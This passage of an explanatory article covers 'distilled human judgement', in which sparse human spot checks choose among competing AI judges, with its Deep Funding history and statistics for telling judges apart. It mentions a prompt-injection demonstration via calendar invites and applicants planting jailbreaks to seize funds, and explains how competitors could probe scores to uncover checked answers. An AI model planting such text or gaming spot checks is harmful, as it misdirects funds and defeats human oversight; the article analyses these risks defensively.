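# Selecting among competing AI judges using sparse human spot checks

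## How the scheme works and where it comes from

Distilled human judgement uses AI systems to make a very large number of judgements when people have time to make only a few. Several competing systems answer every question. People answer a small sample without revealing which questions are in it, and the systems whose answers are closest to the human answers decide the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, named the idea in 2024, and since 2025 its supporters have used it to divide money among open-source software projects.

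Devansh Mehta, who leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and the funding of public goods, explained the scheme in 2025 using the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but grades only 100. Many AI models grade all 1,000. The teacher picks the model whose grades best match hers on those 100 and uses that model's grades for all 1,000. The builders don't know which 100 she graded, so each has to build a model that grades all 1,000 decently.

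An *item* is one question that needs a judgement, such as what grade an assignment deserves or which of two software projects matters more. A *judge* is an AI system, or a person using one, that submits answers to all the items. A *juror* is a person who carefully answers some of the items. A *spot check* is a juror's answer to a sampled item, used to score the judges. The judges alone decide the items that jurors don't check. The *sampling rate* is the share of all items that jurors check, which is 10% in the teacher's case.

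### The procedure

1. The organisers fix the list of items.
2. They draw a sample from the list, normally at random, and keep it hidden from the judges.
3. Jurors answer the sampled items.
4. Every judge hands in answers to the full list.
5. The organisers score each judge with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the judge's answers with the jurors' on the checked items.
6. They choose the judge with the best score, or combine several good ones, usually giving the better ones more weight.
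7. They apply the chosen or combined answers to every item.

Steps 3 and 4 can happen in either order, as long as the judges commit to their answers before they learn what the jurors checked. In Mehta's version, the winning model regrades even the 100 assignments that the teacher has already graded. An organiser could equally well keep the jurors' answers for those items, and the choice makes little difference at a low sampling rate.

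A small invented example shows what can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Six forum posts may or may not break a rule, and the jurors check posts 2 and 5. The table also shows how the jurors would have answered on the other four posts, which a real organiser wouldn't know.

| Post | Jurors | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (yes) | no | yes | yes |
| 2, checked | no | no | no | yes |
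| 3 | (yes) | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | (no) | no | no | no |
| 5, checked | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | (no) | yes | no | yes |
| Matches on the checked pair | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Matches on all six | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Judge A wins the contest and is the worst of the three. On these yes-or-no questions it does no better than a coin.

This was an unlucky draw. Six posts give fifteen possible pairs. Judge B, the best judge, comes first alone on six, shares first place on five and loses on four. If the organisers break ties by lot, B wins about 56% of the time, C 29% and A 16%. Random checking therefore favours the better judge, but only weakly with two checks. Combining the judges would have helped here, because a simple majority vote of the three matches the jurors on five posts out of six. It fails on post 6, where A and C make the same mistake and outvote B.

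### Buterin's proposal

*Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (Buterin, 2018) contains most of the scheme's parts. It imagines a social network with a single trusted moderator, called Doug, who has time to review fewer than 0.01% of posts. Anyone may bet on whether Doug would approve or reject a given post, and readers' software hides posts with more money bet on rejection than on approval. Bets on a post are settled if Doug reviews it and refunded if he doesn't. Because he might review any post, bettors have a reason to predict his verdict on all of them. Buterin thought a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes its decisions by votes on a blockchain, should eventually do Doug's job, since a single moderator could bet on his own verdicts.

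He wrote that the scheme suited posts that were unambiguously spam or scams, but that it should not replace ordinary voting on anything more subjective, because those votes should measure what the community thinks rather than what it expects a moderator to think. Later uses of the idea involve judgments much more subjective than identifying spam.

Gooen (2018) suggested a similar scheme in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, in which people, and later AI systems, predict the results of evaluations that would take too much work to carry out on every item, such as reviews of research papers. In Gooen's example, the predictors commit to predictions for every paper in a batch of a hundred, and a respected reviewer then scores ten of them chosen at random.

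The name came in November 2024, with Buterin's *From prediction markets to info finance*. "Info finance" is his term for markets built to find something out. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Info Finance*, he says the designer should "start from a fact that you want to know" and then design the market to elicit that fact from traders. One such fact is what a trusted but slow and expensive human process would decide. Buterin credits the economist Robin Hanson with the method, which is to open a market on what the process would decide if it were used, then actually use it in perhaps 0.01% of cases. At that rate, a million decisions require a hundred human verdicts. Buterin called the result a "distilled" version of the human process, a term from machine learning, where developers distil a large model by training a smaller, cheaper one to imitate it.

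The role of AI in this argument is to cut costs. No skilled trader will study a small question for a few hundred dollars, so markets on small questions tend to work badly. Buterin expected AI traders to give reasonably good information even where only $10 changes hands. One use he had in mind was funding Ethereum's shared software. That funding had become a popularity contest, which favoured projects that campaigned on social media over background work. He proposed instead to map which projects rely on which others, estimate how much credit each deserves, and pay accordingly. The hard part was finding estimates that interested parties could not manipulate, and he wrote that distilled judgement might help with this.

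He announced Deep Funding, the first attempt at this, in December 2024. It began as a contest with prizes and later added a version in which participants bet on their answers. *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*, on Deep Funding's site, describes three parts: a graph of the software that Ethereum depends on, an open competition for models that put weights on the links in the graph, and a jury that checks a random selection. The eventual goal was 15,000 weights, and $170,000 was to be distributed among software projects according to the winning models' weights. Jurors only had to say which of two projects had been more valuable to Ethereum's success, while a judge had to give every project a share of the credit, with the shares adding up to one. Scoring a judge therefore requires working out what its shares imply about each pair that a juror compared.

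Buterin's February 2025 essay, "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", turned the design into a general recipe for governance. *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, by Kleros, a company that settles online disputes with randomly selected jurors, summarises the recipe as people supplying a small number of high-quality judgements, which AI systems and traders scale up in an open competition. The info finance essay had already used a similar metaphor, with the market as the engine and some trusted mechanism outside finance doing the steering.

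### Why a contest, and what it is supposed to guarantee

Buterin's main objection to the simpler option of letting one good AI system decide is that people will attack it. He was responding in September 2025 to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, co-founder of the company EdisonWatch, which suggested that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into giving up a user's private data. In a post quoted in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against 'Naive AI Governance'* (Richardson, 2025), he wrote that if an AI hands out money, applicants will plant a jailbreak (text that overrides a model's instructions) and a demand for all the money "in as many places as they can". He thought an open contest would be more robust for two reasons. It supplies a variety of models at any one time, so a trick that works on one may not work on the others. It also gives both the people who submit models and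 outside speculators a financial reason to look for such tricks and correct for them quickly.

Both reasons are sound, but only under certain conditions. Variety helps only to the extent that the models fail on different items, and competitors who all build on the same two or three commercial systems may well fall for the same planted text. The financial reason depends on how often jurors check. Suppose a project hides such text in ten items. At the teacher's sampling rate of 10%, the chance that jurors check at least one of the ten is about 65%. At 0.01%, it is about one in a thousand, and a competitor who has built a filter against planted text would seldom earn anything from it.

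Mehta fears a future in which each company has one central AI, trained on its executives' data, and employees depend on its goodwill for promotions and budgets. He would prefer a marketplace of models. All the models would answer the questions that executives face, the executives would decide some of those questions themselves, and the models that best matched their decisions would decide the rest. A dissatisfied company could easily switch models. Mehta connects this to the alignment problem, which is how to build powerful AI that does what its operators want. He concludes that under distilled human judgement, only AI that accurately predicts its operators' decisions gets any power.

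As it stands that is too loose to test. For each judge, take the average error over the unchecked items, measured against the answers that the operators would have given had they taken up each item with the care of a spot check. Mehta's claim then comes to this:

- the judge that wins on the checked items has an average error on the unchecked items close to the lowest that any competitor achieved;
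- that error also falls below a limit that the operators set in advance;
- both remain true when competitors know the rules and have money riding on the result.

The middle condition is easy to forget, but a contest always produces a winner, so if every entry is poor, a poor judge will be put in charge. After the contest closes, organisers could check the first two conditions directly by sending jurors a random batch of unchecked items and scoring the winner and its rivals on them.

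Even if all three hold, they establish less than the word "alignment" suggests. Mehta uses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with someone when it is *trying* to do what that person wants. Spot checks compare answers but don't test what the AI is trying to do. This may not matter much for a fixed list of questions, because a judge that has already submitted all its answers can't change them after it wins. But in Mehta's company the winning model goes on to answer new questions, so a good record on old ones is weaker protection. The company's executives also choose which questions to keep, so their checks are not a random sample.

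### Relatives and near relatives

The most obvious alternative is to train a model on the jurors' answers. Christiano (2016) proposed this for online discussion in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*. A trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments, and a machine-learning model predicts the moderator's judgements of the rest, using ordinary users' judgements as further input. *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes how the research organisation Ought dealt with scarce labels. A careful verdict on whether a headline is truthful might take five hours of research, so Ought also collected many quick judgements and trained models on both kinds to predict the slow ones. In these designs, one team builds one model and trains it on the human answers. In a contest, outsiders build the judges with whatever data and methods they like, and the organisers use the human answers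 only to choose among the finished judges. Picking one judge out of twenty takes much less information than teaching a model how to judge. The distinction is less clear when organisers publish some of the jurors' answers for competitors to learn from.

The owner of a single AI grader, without a contest, should still compare its answers with a human sample. But if the grader does badly, the owner learns only that something is wrong and has no other grader to switch to.

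People also confuse the scheme with futarchy, perhaps because Hanson is behind both. Kleros dates futarchy to 2000 and gives Hanson's slogan for it: "Vote values, but bet beliefs." Citizens vote on a measure of success, such as national income. Traders then bet on what national income will be if the government adopts policy A, and separately on what it will be if the government adopts policy B. The government adopts the policy with the better forecast, and official statistics settle the bets on that policy some years later. Under distilled human judgement, a person's verdict settles the bets, and it can come the next day. Kleros presents the human verdict as a cure for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. People can game a number such as national income, but a trusted person looking at the result would notice. That seems right for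 crude gaming, but Goodhart's law also applies to the juror's opinion, which is now what everyone aims at.

Two older practices resemble the scheme more closely. Machine-learning researchers have long measured models on a held-out test set, which is data the model did not see in training, and competition sites such as Kaggle rank entrants this way. The organisers of Deep Funding make the same comparison in the description on Karma HQ, a site that lists funding programmes, which says the jury's choices "serve as test data" for picking a winning model. A Kaggle organiser usually has an answer for every test example, but here nobody has answered most of the items. The other precedent is the hidden test question in crowdsourcing, where an employer puts questions with known answers into a worker's queue to check whether the worker is paying attention.

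### What has to be true for it to work

The procedure rests on four assumptions, and most of the ways it can fail are failures of one of them.

First, the sample has to represent the full list. A random draw does this on average, but organisers have good reasons to depart from one, because juror time is scarce and some items look more worth checking than others. In Kleros's trial run, traders predicted how the company's technology chief, Clément Lesaege, would rate 16 films. He would watch five of them: the three with the highest predictions, one chosen at random and one he picked himself. This selection is biased towards films he was expected to like, so it gives little evidence of how well traders foresaw which ones he would dislike. The betting version of Deep Funding, described by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta in *Deep Funding*, has a similar bias, because it sends jurors to items whose prices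 swing widely or whose evaluation somebody has paid for.

Judges must also be unable to recognise the checked items. Yeung and colleagues compare the competitor to a student who has to study every topic because any of them might come up in the exam. A student who can predict the questions from previous years' papers can skip the other topics. Similarly, if jurors receive only famous projects because nobody can find a juror who knows the obscure ones, competitors will work that out and put their effort into the famous ones.

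The labels, which are the jurors' answers, have to be the judgements that the organisers want to scale up, without large errors in one direction. In Yeung and colleagues' formula, if a project's true share of the credit is *w* and jurors on average misjudge it by *b*, a perfectly informed trader will push its price to *w* + *b*, so the market reproduces the jurors' bias along with their judgement. They accept that a small jury will be noisy and may be biased. Their remedy is to hide who the jurors are, so that traders cannot predict *b* and can do no better than aim for *w*. This should work against the quirks of particular jurors, but it seems unlikely to work against a bias that most possible jurors share, such as a preference for projects they have heard of, because traders can predict that without knowing who the jurors are.

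Finally, competitors must not be able to use the scores to find the checked answers by trial and error. In the six-post example, suppose the organisers show each competitor a score after every submission. A competitor can submit any list of answers, then change one answer at a time. If the score changes, that post was checked, and the direction of the change reveals the jurors' answer. After at most seven submissions, the competitor has a perfect score on posts 2 and 5, even if it answered the other four at random.

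## How many human labels it takes to tell judges apart

We assume for now that judges can't revise their answers, that organisers draw the checked items at random, and that every spot check is correct. Even then, a judge's score on the checked items only estimates its accuracy, the share of all items on which it gives the answer a juror would have given. When the estimates are poor, a bad judge can win by luck, as Judge A did in the six-post example. Jurors do make mistakes, which raises most of the numbers below. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, when the label budget is large enough, labelling new items can help more than getting second opinions on items already labelled.

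### Why the length of the list hardly matters

A judge that is right on 80% of a very long list of items will get about 80 of 100 randomly checked items right, but rarely exactly 80. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the sample score and the true accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. In about 95% of samples, the score is within two standard errors of the true accuracy, here between 72% and 88%.

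The length of the list affects the standard error only through a correction for sampling from a finite list, which multiplies the standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the number of items and *n* the number of checks. For Mehta's teacher, who grades 100 assignments out of 1,000, the correction lowers the standard error from 4 points to 3.8. For Buterin's hundred human verdicts on a million decisions, it has almost no effect. Buterin's sample therefore measures a judge's accuracy almost as precisely as the teacher's, even though the teacher's sampling rate is a thousand times higher.

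The number of human checks needed to score judges doesn't grow with the number of decisions they make, which is the best argument for sparse spot checks, though the sampling rate still matters for catching planted text. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of checks, so halving it takes four times as many, and reducing it from 4 points to 1 takes 1,600 checks.

### A bound that covers every judge at once

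With twenty judges, any of their scores could be misleading, but a standard argument gives a margin of error that holds for all of them at once.

It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963. For a single judge, the probability that its score on *n* random checks misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²), whatever that accuracy is. For *m* judges, the probability that at least one score misses by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 2*m*e^(−2*n*ε²). This step works even if the judges make the same mistakes. Now choose an acceptable risk *d*, set the sum equal to *d*, and solve for ε:

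ε = √( ln(2*m*/*d*) / (2*n*) )

With probability at least 1 − *d*, every judge's score is within ε of its true accuracy. The table gives ε in percentage points for *d* = 0.05.

| Judges | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 21.2 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 23.8 | 7.5 | 2.4 |

The margin grows very slowly down the columns because *m* appears inside a logarithm. Going from 20 judges to 2,000 requires about 70% more checks to keep the same precision. An organiser can therefore open the contest to almost anyone, provided the entrants submit their final answers before they see any scores. The margin does not account for competitors who resubmit after seeing each score.

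The guarantee for the winner is weaker than the table suggests. The winner's score may be too high by ε while the best judge's is too low by ε, so the winner could be up to 2ε worse than the best judge. With 20 judges, this gap is about 12 points at 1,000 checks. At 100 checks it is 37 points, which guarantees almost nothing on yes-or-no questions.

Hoeffding's inequality gives wide margins because it has to cover the worst case. For judges whose accuracy is near 80%, the normal approximation narrows the margin at 100 checks from 18 points to about 12, and at 1,000 checks from 6 points to about 4. Even so, 100 checks are too few to rank twenty decent judges.

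### Comparing two judges on the same items

All the judges answer the same checked items, so organisers can compare any two of them item by item. An item helps show which judge is better only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. On yes-or-no questions, these are the items on which the two judges disagree.

Take one judge that is right on 82% of items and another that is right on 80%, and suppose they disagree on 10%. The first must then be right on 6% of all items where the second is wrong, and the second right on 4% where the first is wrong. Telling them apart is like finding out whether a coin lands heads 60% of the time, when only one check in ten yields a toss. A common standard asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, from a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. The number of checks needed is roughly

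*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,950

Those 1,950 checks would contain about 195 disagreements between the judges, and the better judge should match the human label in about 117 of them. If the organisers scored each judge on its own random sample, the 0.10 in the formula would become about 0.31, and each judge would need about 6,000 checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that separate samples require more checks because treating them as unrelated counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), two models' scores each have a standard error of 4 points. The scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the models answered different questions, but by only 8 if they answered the same ones.

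The usual test for such data is the exact McNemar test, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies to AI graders. It compares the number of items that only the first judge got right with the number that only the second got right, and gives the probability that fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven.

An organiser who only has to pick one judge can accept less certainty. With 100 checks, the 82% judge beats the 80% judge about 74% of the time if a coin toss breaks ties, and with 1,000 checks about 98% of the time. Picking the worse judge lowers accuracy by two points, which means 20,000 more errors per million decisions. Most organisers would probably accept a one-in-four chance of that to save 1,850 human judgements. But if a contest pays much more for first place than for second, luck largely decides who gets the extra money when there are only 100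 checks.

### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose that 100 judges are each right on 80% of the list and make their mistakes independently. On 100 checks, their scores will scatter around 80% with a standard error of 4 points, and the top score will be 89.4% on average. The judge with that score will still be right on only 80% of the unchecked items. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

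The curse undermines any minimum standard organisers set for the winning score. If they require 85%, at least one of these hundred judges is almost certain to pass. With 1,000 checks, the top score falls to about 83%. The inflation is also smaller when judges fail on the same items, because their scores are then similar.

Real judges differ in accuracy, so a high score partly reflects skill. Suppose the judges' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, sampling noise adds a standard deviation of 4 points, and both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of true accuracy for a judge that scored 90% is then 80 + 10 × 3²/(3² + 4²), or 83.6%, so by this estimate nearly two-thirds of its 10-point lead over the average is luck.

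The cleanest remedy is to score the winning judge again on a fresh random batch of human labels. That score is unbiased because the batch played no part in the choice, though with 100 labels it still has a margin of about 8 points either way. The fresh labels come out of the same budget as the ones used to choose the winner. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats the design of judge panels as a problem of allocating limited labels, in which a larger pool of judges can add information but also uses up labels needed for calibration and validation. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of judges, so adding judges requires few extra labels, as long as enough remain for the second batch.

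### Rare failures

Average accuracy hides failures that are rare but serious, such as giving a grant to a project because its description contained a planted command. If a judge fails this way on a share *p* of items, the chance that *n* random checks find no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A judge with no such failures in 100 checks may still have a failure rate of 3%, or 30,000 items in a million. Ruling out a rate above one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 checks with no failures.

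The rule assumes that the organisers picked the judge before seeing the results of the checks. If they choose one of 20 judges because its record is clean, the 3 becomes ln(20/0.05), or about 6, and the upper bound on the judge's failure rate after 100 clean checks is about 6%.

No realistic jury can answer 30,000 items carefully. An organiser who is worried about a particular kind of failure would learn more from a few dozen items designed to provoke it than from thousands drawn at random.

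### Choosing which items to check

If judges submit their answers before the jurors start work, the organisers can see every disagreement. The 82% judge and the 80% judge disagree on 100,000 items in a million. If jurors check a random sample of only those items, about 195 checks can tell the judges apart as reliably as 1,950 checks sampled from all items. The gap in overall accuracy is the share of items on which the judges disagree multiplied by the difference in their accuracy on those items, which here is 10% × (60% − 40%), or 2 points.

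I know of no cheaper way to compare two judges.

Checking only the items on which judges disagree saves labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because two judges that are 82% and 80% accurate look the same as two that are 62% and 60% accurate. It also misses any mistake that all the judges share. The saving shrinks as more judges are added, since 20 judges form 190 pairs and an item that separates one pair may not separate another. Organisers could mix the two kinds of check if they correct for the items' unequal chances of selection.

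In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to chatbots, which write free text instead of answering yes or no. For each pair of models, they select the instructions whose two responses differ most in meaning, with a penalty for instructions that resemble those already selected. People then choose the better response or declare a tie, and the Elo system used in chess turns the results into a ranking. The number of human comparisons depends on the number of models and the number of instructions per pair, not on the size of the instruction pool, so the pool can be as large as computing costs allow.

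A ranking of eight models based on the most extreme disagreements between their responses looked sensible, with GPT-4-Turbo first and Vicuna-13B last. But choosing the most extreme disagreements is riskier than drawing at random from all disagreements, because a model could win on the instructions where responses diverge most and lose on the milder disagreements, which may be far more common.

Other methods choose items to measure one system's accuracy more precisely. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a small model's results to predict where a larger model's results will vary most, and assigns more labels there. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice knowledge test, 144 labels chosen this way gave the same error as 200 random ones. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) reports a much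 larger gain, up to five times the effective sample size, from combining adaptive selection with other models' past results on the same questions. That gain won't carry over easily to selecting judges, because it relies on past results marked against an answer key, and nobody has marked any judge on the unchecked items. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that no selection rule was best on every dataset and that random sampling was a competitive baseline.

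*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well one AI grader agrees with people. It draws 20 random subsets of the items and computes how closely the grader's scores track those of several other AI models on each subset. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full list. The hope is that a subset with typical agreement among the models will also have typical agreement between the grader and people.

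Across 75 settings with budgets of 5 to 50 human labels, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. It beat random selection in 84% of comparisons when results were averaged over 40 trials per setting, but in only 54% of single trials. The single-trial figure is more relevant to an organiser, who runs the contest once, and that advantage had disappeared at 50 labels. The method doesn't address which of several judges is best, so it is most useful for vetting one grader with a couple of dozen expert labels.

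### Correcting a judge's average

Another way to stretch labels is to let an AI system answer everything and use the human answers to measure and remove its bias. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues gave this method the name prediction-powered inference in 2023. Write *f* for the judge's answer to an item and *y* for the juror's, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The estimate of the jurors' average over the whole list is

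(average of *f* over the *N* unchecked items) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n* checked items)

The first part is precise but biased, and the second estimates the bias.

Suppose a judge says that 12.4% of a million posts break a rule. Jurors check 400 posts at random, with these results:

| | Jurors: breaks the rule | Jurors: doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: breaks the rule | 44 | 4 |
| Judge: doesn't | 16 | 336 |

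The jurors find 60 violations (15%) and the judge finds 48 (12%), so the judge's rate is 3 points too low. The corrected estimate is 12.4 + 3.0, or 15.4%. Its standard error is 1.1 points, almost all of it from the variation in *y* − *f*. The jurors' answers alone would give 15.0% with a standard error of 1.8 points. Using the judge therefore makes 400 checks as informative as about 1,040 checks without it.

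A refined version multiplies the judge's answers by a weight chosen to minimise the error. When there are far more unchecked than checked items, the human labels give as precise an estimate as 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's answers and the jurors'. In the example, ρ² is 0.63 and the factor is 2.7. A judge whose answers are uncorrelated with the jurors' gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't make the estimate worse.

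Skipping the correction can make results badly wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways of estimating how often people prefer one model to another. When GPT-4o-mini graded Gemini 2.5 Pro, the intervals computed from its uncorrected average never contained the true figure. Small samples cause another problem, related to the rule of three. If an AI grader matches the jurors on all of 30 checks, its measured error is zero and the formula gives almost no uncertainty. As a cautious adjustment, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative.

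Prediction-powered inference corrects totals and averages, but not individual decisions. The organisers in the example now know that the judge misses about 30,000 more posts than it wrongly flags, but they don't know which posts it misjudged. In a contest, the method is more useful for estimating the judges' scores.

### The limit of a factor of two

To use it that way, organisers need another AI system to mark the competitors' answers in place of the jurors on unchecked items. Researchers call such a system an "LLM judge", but here it is called a *grader* to distinguish it from the judges in the contest. Organisers then use the jurors' answers on the checked items to correct the grader's marks.

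*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many human labels a grader can save. If the grader marks answers correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the judge gives correct answers, then ρ², the squared correlation between its marks and the true marks, is at most one half. The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is therefore at most 2, so the grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many items it marks. The theorem covers random sampling, right-or-wrong marks, and every unbiased method that treats the grader as a black box.

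The limit exists because, when the grader makes at least as many mistakes as the judge, at least half of the answers it marks wrong are actually right. Suppose a judge and a grader are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items, with independent errors. The grader marks 18% of the judge's answers wrong, and half of those marks are mistaken. This gives a ρ² of 0.39, so 100 human checks give the same precision as 164 would without the grader. If the grader instead makes a tenth as many mistakes as the judge, the limit rises from 2 to 20.

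In distilled human judgement, the condition will usually hold for the judges that matter. On yes-or-no items, a grader that is more accurate than the best competitor is also a better judge, so the organisers should let it decide. The exception is a grader that is too expensive to run on a million items but affordable on ten thousand. Weak judges are easier to grade cheaply, but organisers gain little from knowing exactly how weak they are.

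Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, the original version of the knowledge test above, and on MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbot responses. When the grader marked answers only as right or wrong, the best possible factor stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. Letting the grader give probabilities helped a little. They also showed why organisers shouldn't rank judges on a grader's marks alone. If two judges are right wherever the grader is right, and also on some items where it is wrong, each extra correct answer counts as a disagreement with the grader, so the better judge gets the lower mark. Ranking the ten best models by the marks of Llama-3-70B, which answers 79% of MMLU correctly, put them badly out of order.

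### Later work on the limit

Work from 2026 is mostly less encouraging, because comparing two judges depends on the difference between their scores and not on either score alone. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt the formula to differences. The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a squared correlation of 0.4 saves about 40%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that this correlation can be higher or lower than the correlation for either score by itself.

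In the one direct comparison, the gain from adding automatic graders to human labels was lower for the difference between two agents than for a single agent's success rate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested 15 graders on 1,106 records of four AI agents carrying out web tasks, which experts had marked as successes or failures. On average, adding a grader gave the same precision as having 1.64 times as many human labels for a single agent's success rate, and 1.30 times as many for the difference between two agents. Under simplifying assumptions, Li shows that the gain for a difference equals the gain for a single score multiplied by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*ₑ), where *r* is the correlation between the two agents' successes and *r*ₑ is the correlation between the grader's errors on them. Agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes *r* high and lowers the gain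 for a difference.

With 80 labelled tasks, the corrected intervals were 13% narrower than intervals from human labels alone. Checking more of the tasks on which the grader gave the two agents different marks also beat random checking, but the gain was much smaller than the tenfold saving in the yes-or-no example. This is probably because the grader's marks only estimated where the agents differed, whereas organisers can see directly where two judges disagree.

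Li also found that a correction measured on one system doesn't transfer to the next. On SWE-bench, where coding agents try to fix real software bugs and automatic tests check whether they succeeded, reusing the previous version's correction raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. The graders more often passed failed attempts when they came from stronger agents. Each judge being compared therefore needs its own correction, but this requires no extra labels because the same spot check scores every judge.

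These gains are worth having where expert time is expensive. They don't turn 100 checks into 1,000.

An organiser who can't separate the leading judges can report a range of possible ranks for each instead of a single rank. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues compute such ranges for language models by combining a few human comparisons with many by an AI grader. With large samples, the ranges jointly contain the true ranking with a probability that the user sets in advance. In a contest between judges, the organisers could choose on cost among those whose range includes first place, or split the prize between them.

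Organisers could also combine the judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Yanran Li, 2026) compared keeping only the few most accurate judges with keeping all of them and using labelled items to calibrate the combined vote, which means learning how far to trust it. On four collections of questions with known answers, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top five judges. Without calibration, dropping weak judges could still improve accuracy, so the finding matters most to organisers who want to know how confident to be in each decision. The study also used more labels than a small jury supplies, from about 175 in the smallest collection to about 1,500 in the largest.

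## What the jurors' labels measure

So far we have treated every spot check as correct. Real jurors disagree, and how much they disagree depends partly on what the organisers ask them.

### The form of the question

The simplest approach is to ask jurors for a score, say out of ten. Athalye, who has written about judging competitions, points out that a juror scoring the first entry has nothing to compare it with. Their outlook changes as they see more entries, so the results depend on the order. Asking which of two projects matters more avoids this, because the juror sees both at once, but it doesn't record how much more. A juror who picks the programming language Solidity over a small utility gives the same answer whether Solidity is twice or two hundred times as valuable.

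Deep Funding needed the size of the difference because it pays projects in proportion to their value. David Gasquez (2025), who competed in the Deep Funding contests, argues in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* that people find it easier to say they prefer A to B than to say A should get 30% and B 20%, and that nobody could set such percentages for thousands of projects. The organisers instead asked jurors which of two projects is more valuable to Ethereum and how many times more valuable it is. Jurors could give any multiplier from 1 to 1,024.

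The organisers have debated dropping the second part. They kept it to prevent "peanut butter" spreads, in which every project gets a similar amount, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update on the round that followed the trial. When shares are nearly equal, a team can almost double its income by splitting one project into two.

Their worry is reasonable, because choices alone say little about how unequal the shares should be. Choices are usually turned into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which infers the gap between two projects, A and B, from how often people prefer one to the other. If every juror prefers A, the gap could be any size above some minimum. If jurors are split, the model gives A and B similar scores. It therefore measures how widely jurors agree, not how much more A is worth. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues extend the model to finer-grained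 answers in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*.

*Lessons from Building Verdict* (Allan Niemerg, 2026) describes two other questions that worked badly. Jurors disliked naming the least valuable project, which meant scanning a list that many of them hadn't read. They also found it harder to name a project of similar value to a given one than to compare two random projects.

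### From ratios to shares

Write *w*ᵢ for project *i*'s share of the credit and *s*ᵢ for its natural logarithm. Umer Farooq, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, shows how each answer then becomes a simple equation. If a juror says that project *i* is *r* times as valuable as project *j*, then

ln *r* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + error

The organisers find the values of *s* that best fit all the answers, convert them back with *w*ᵢ = e^*s*ᵢ, and scale the results to add up to one.

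Suppose jurors say that A is 4 times as valuable as B, B is 3 times as valuable as C, and A is 6 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 12 times C, which contradicts the third. A least-squares fit spreads the contradiction evenly and gives ratios of 3.2, 2.4 and 7.6. A gets 69% of the money, B 22% and C 9%.

Least squares gives extreme answers a lot of influence because it squares the errors. Yeung and colleagues kept squared errors for the 2025 contest, but for the prediction market they chose the Huber loss, which squares small errors and counts large ones only in proportion to their size.

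The choice matters because some answers were very extreme. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. Niemerg reports that this answer, reconciled with the others, led to Solidity receiving about 25% of the funding. The juror may not have intended that and had no way to see it in the voting app. Even the Huber loss didn't prevent lopsided results. Gasquez notes that in the pilot it gave 30% to the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals, which specify changes to the network, and that jurors didn't find this reasonable.

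When jurors state large ratios, judges also score better by giving extreme answers. One entrant in the next contest began with nearly equal shares for 98 projects and made them steadily more unequal. The score improved at every reported step, and in the last one Solidity's share was about 37%.

### What the jurors answered
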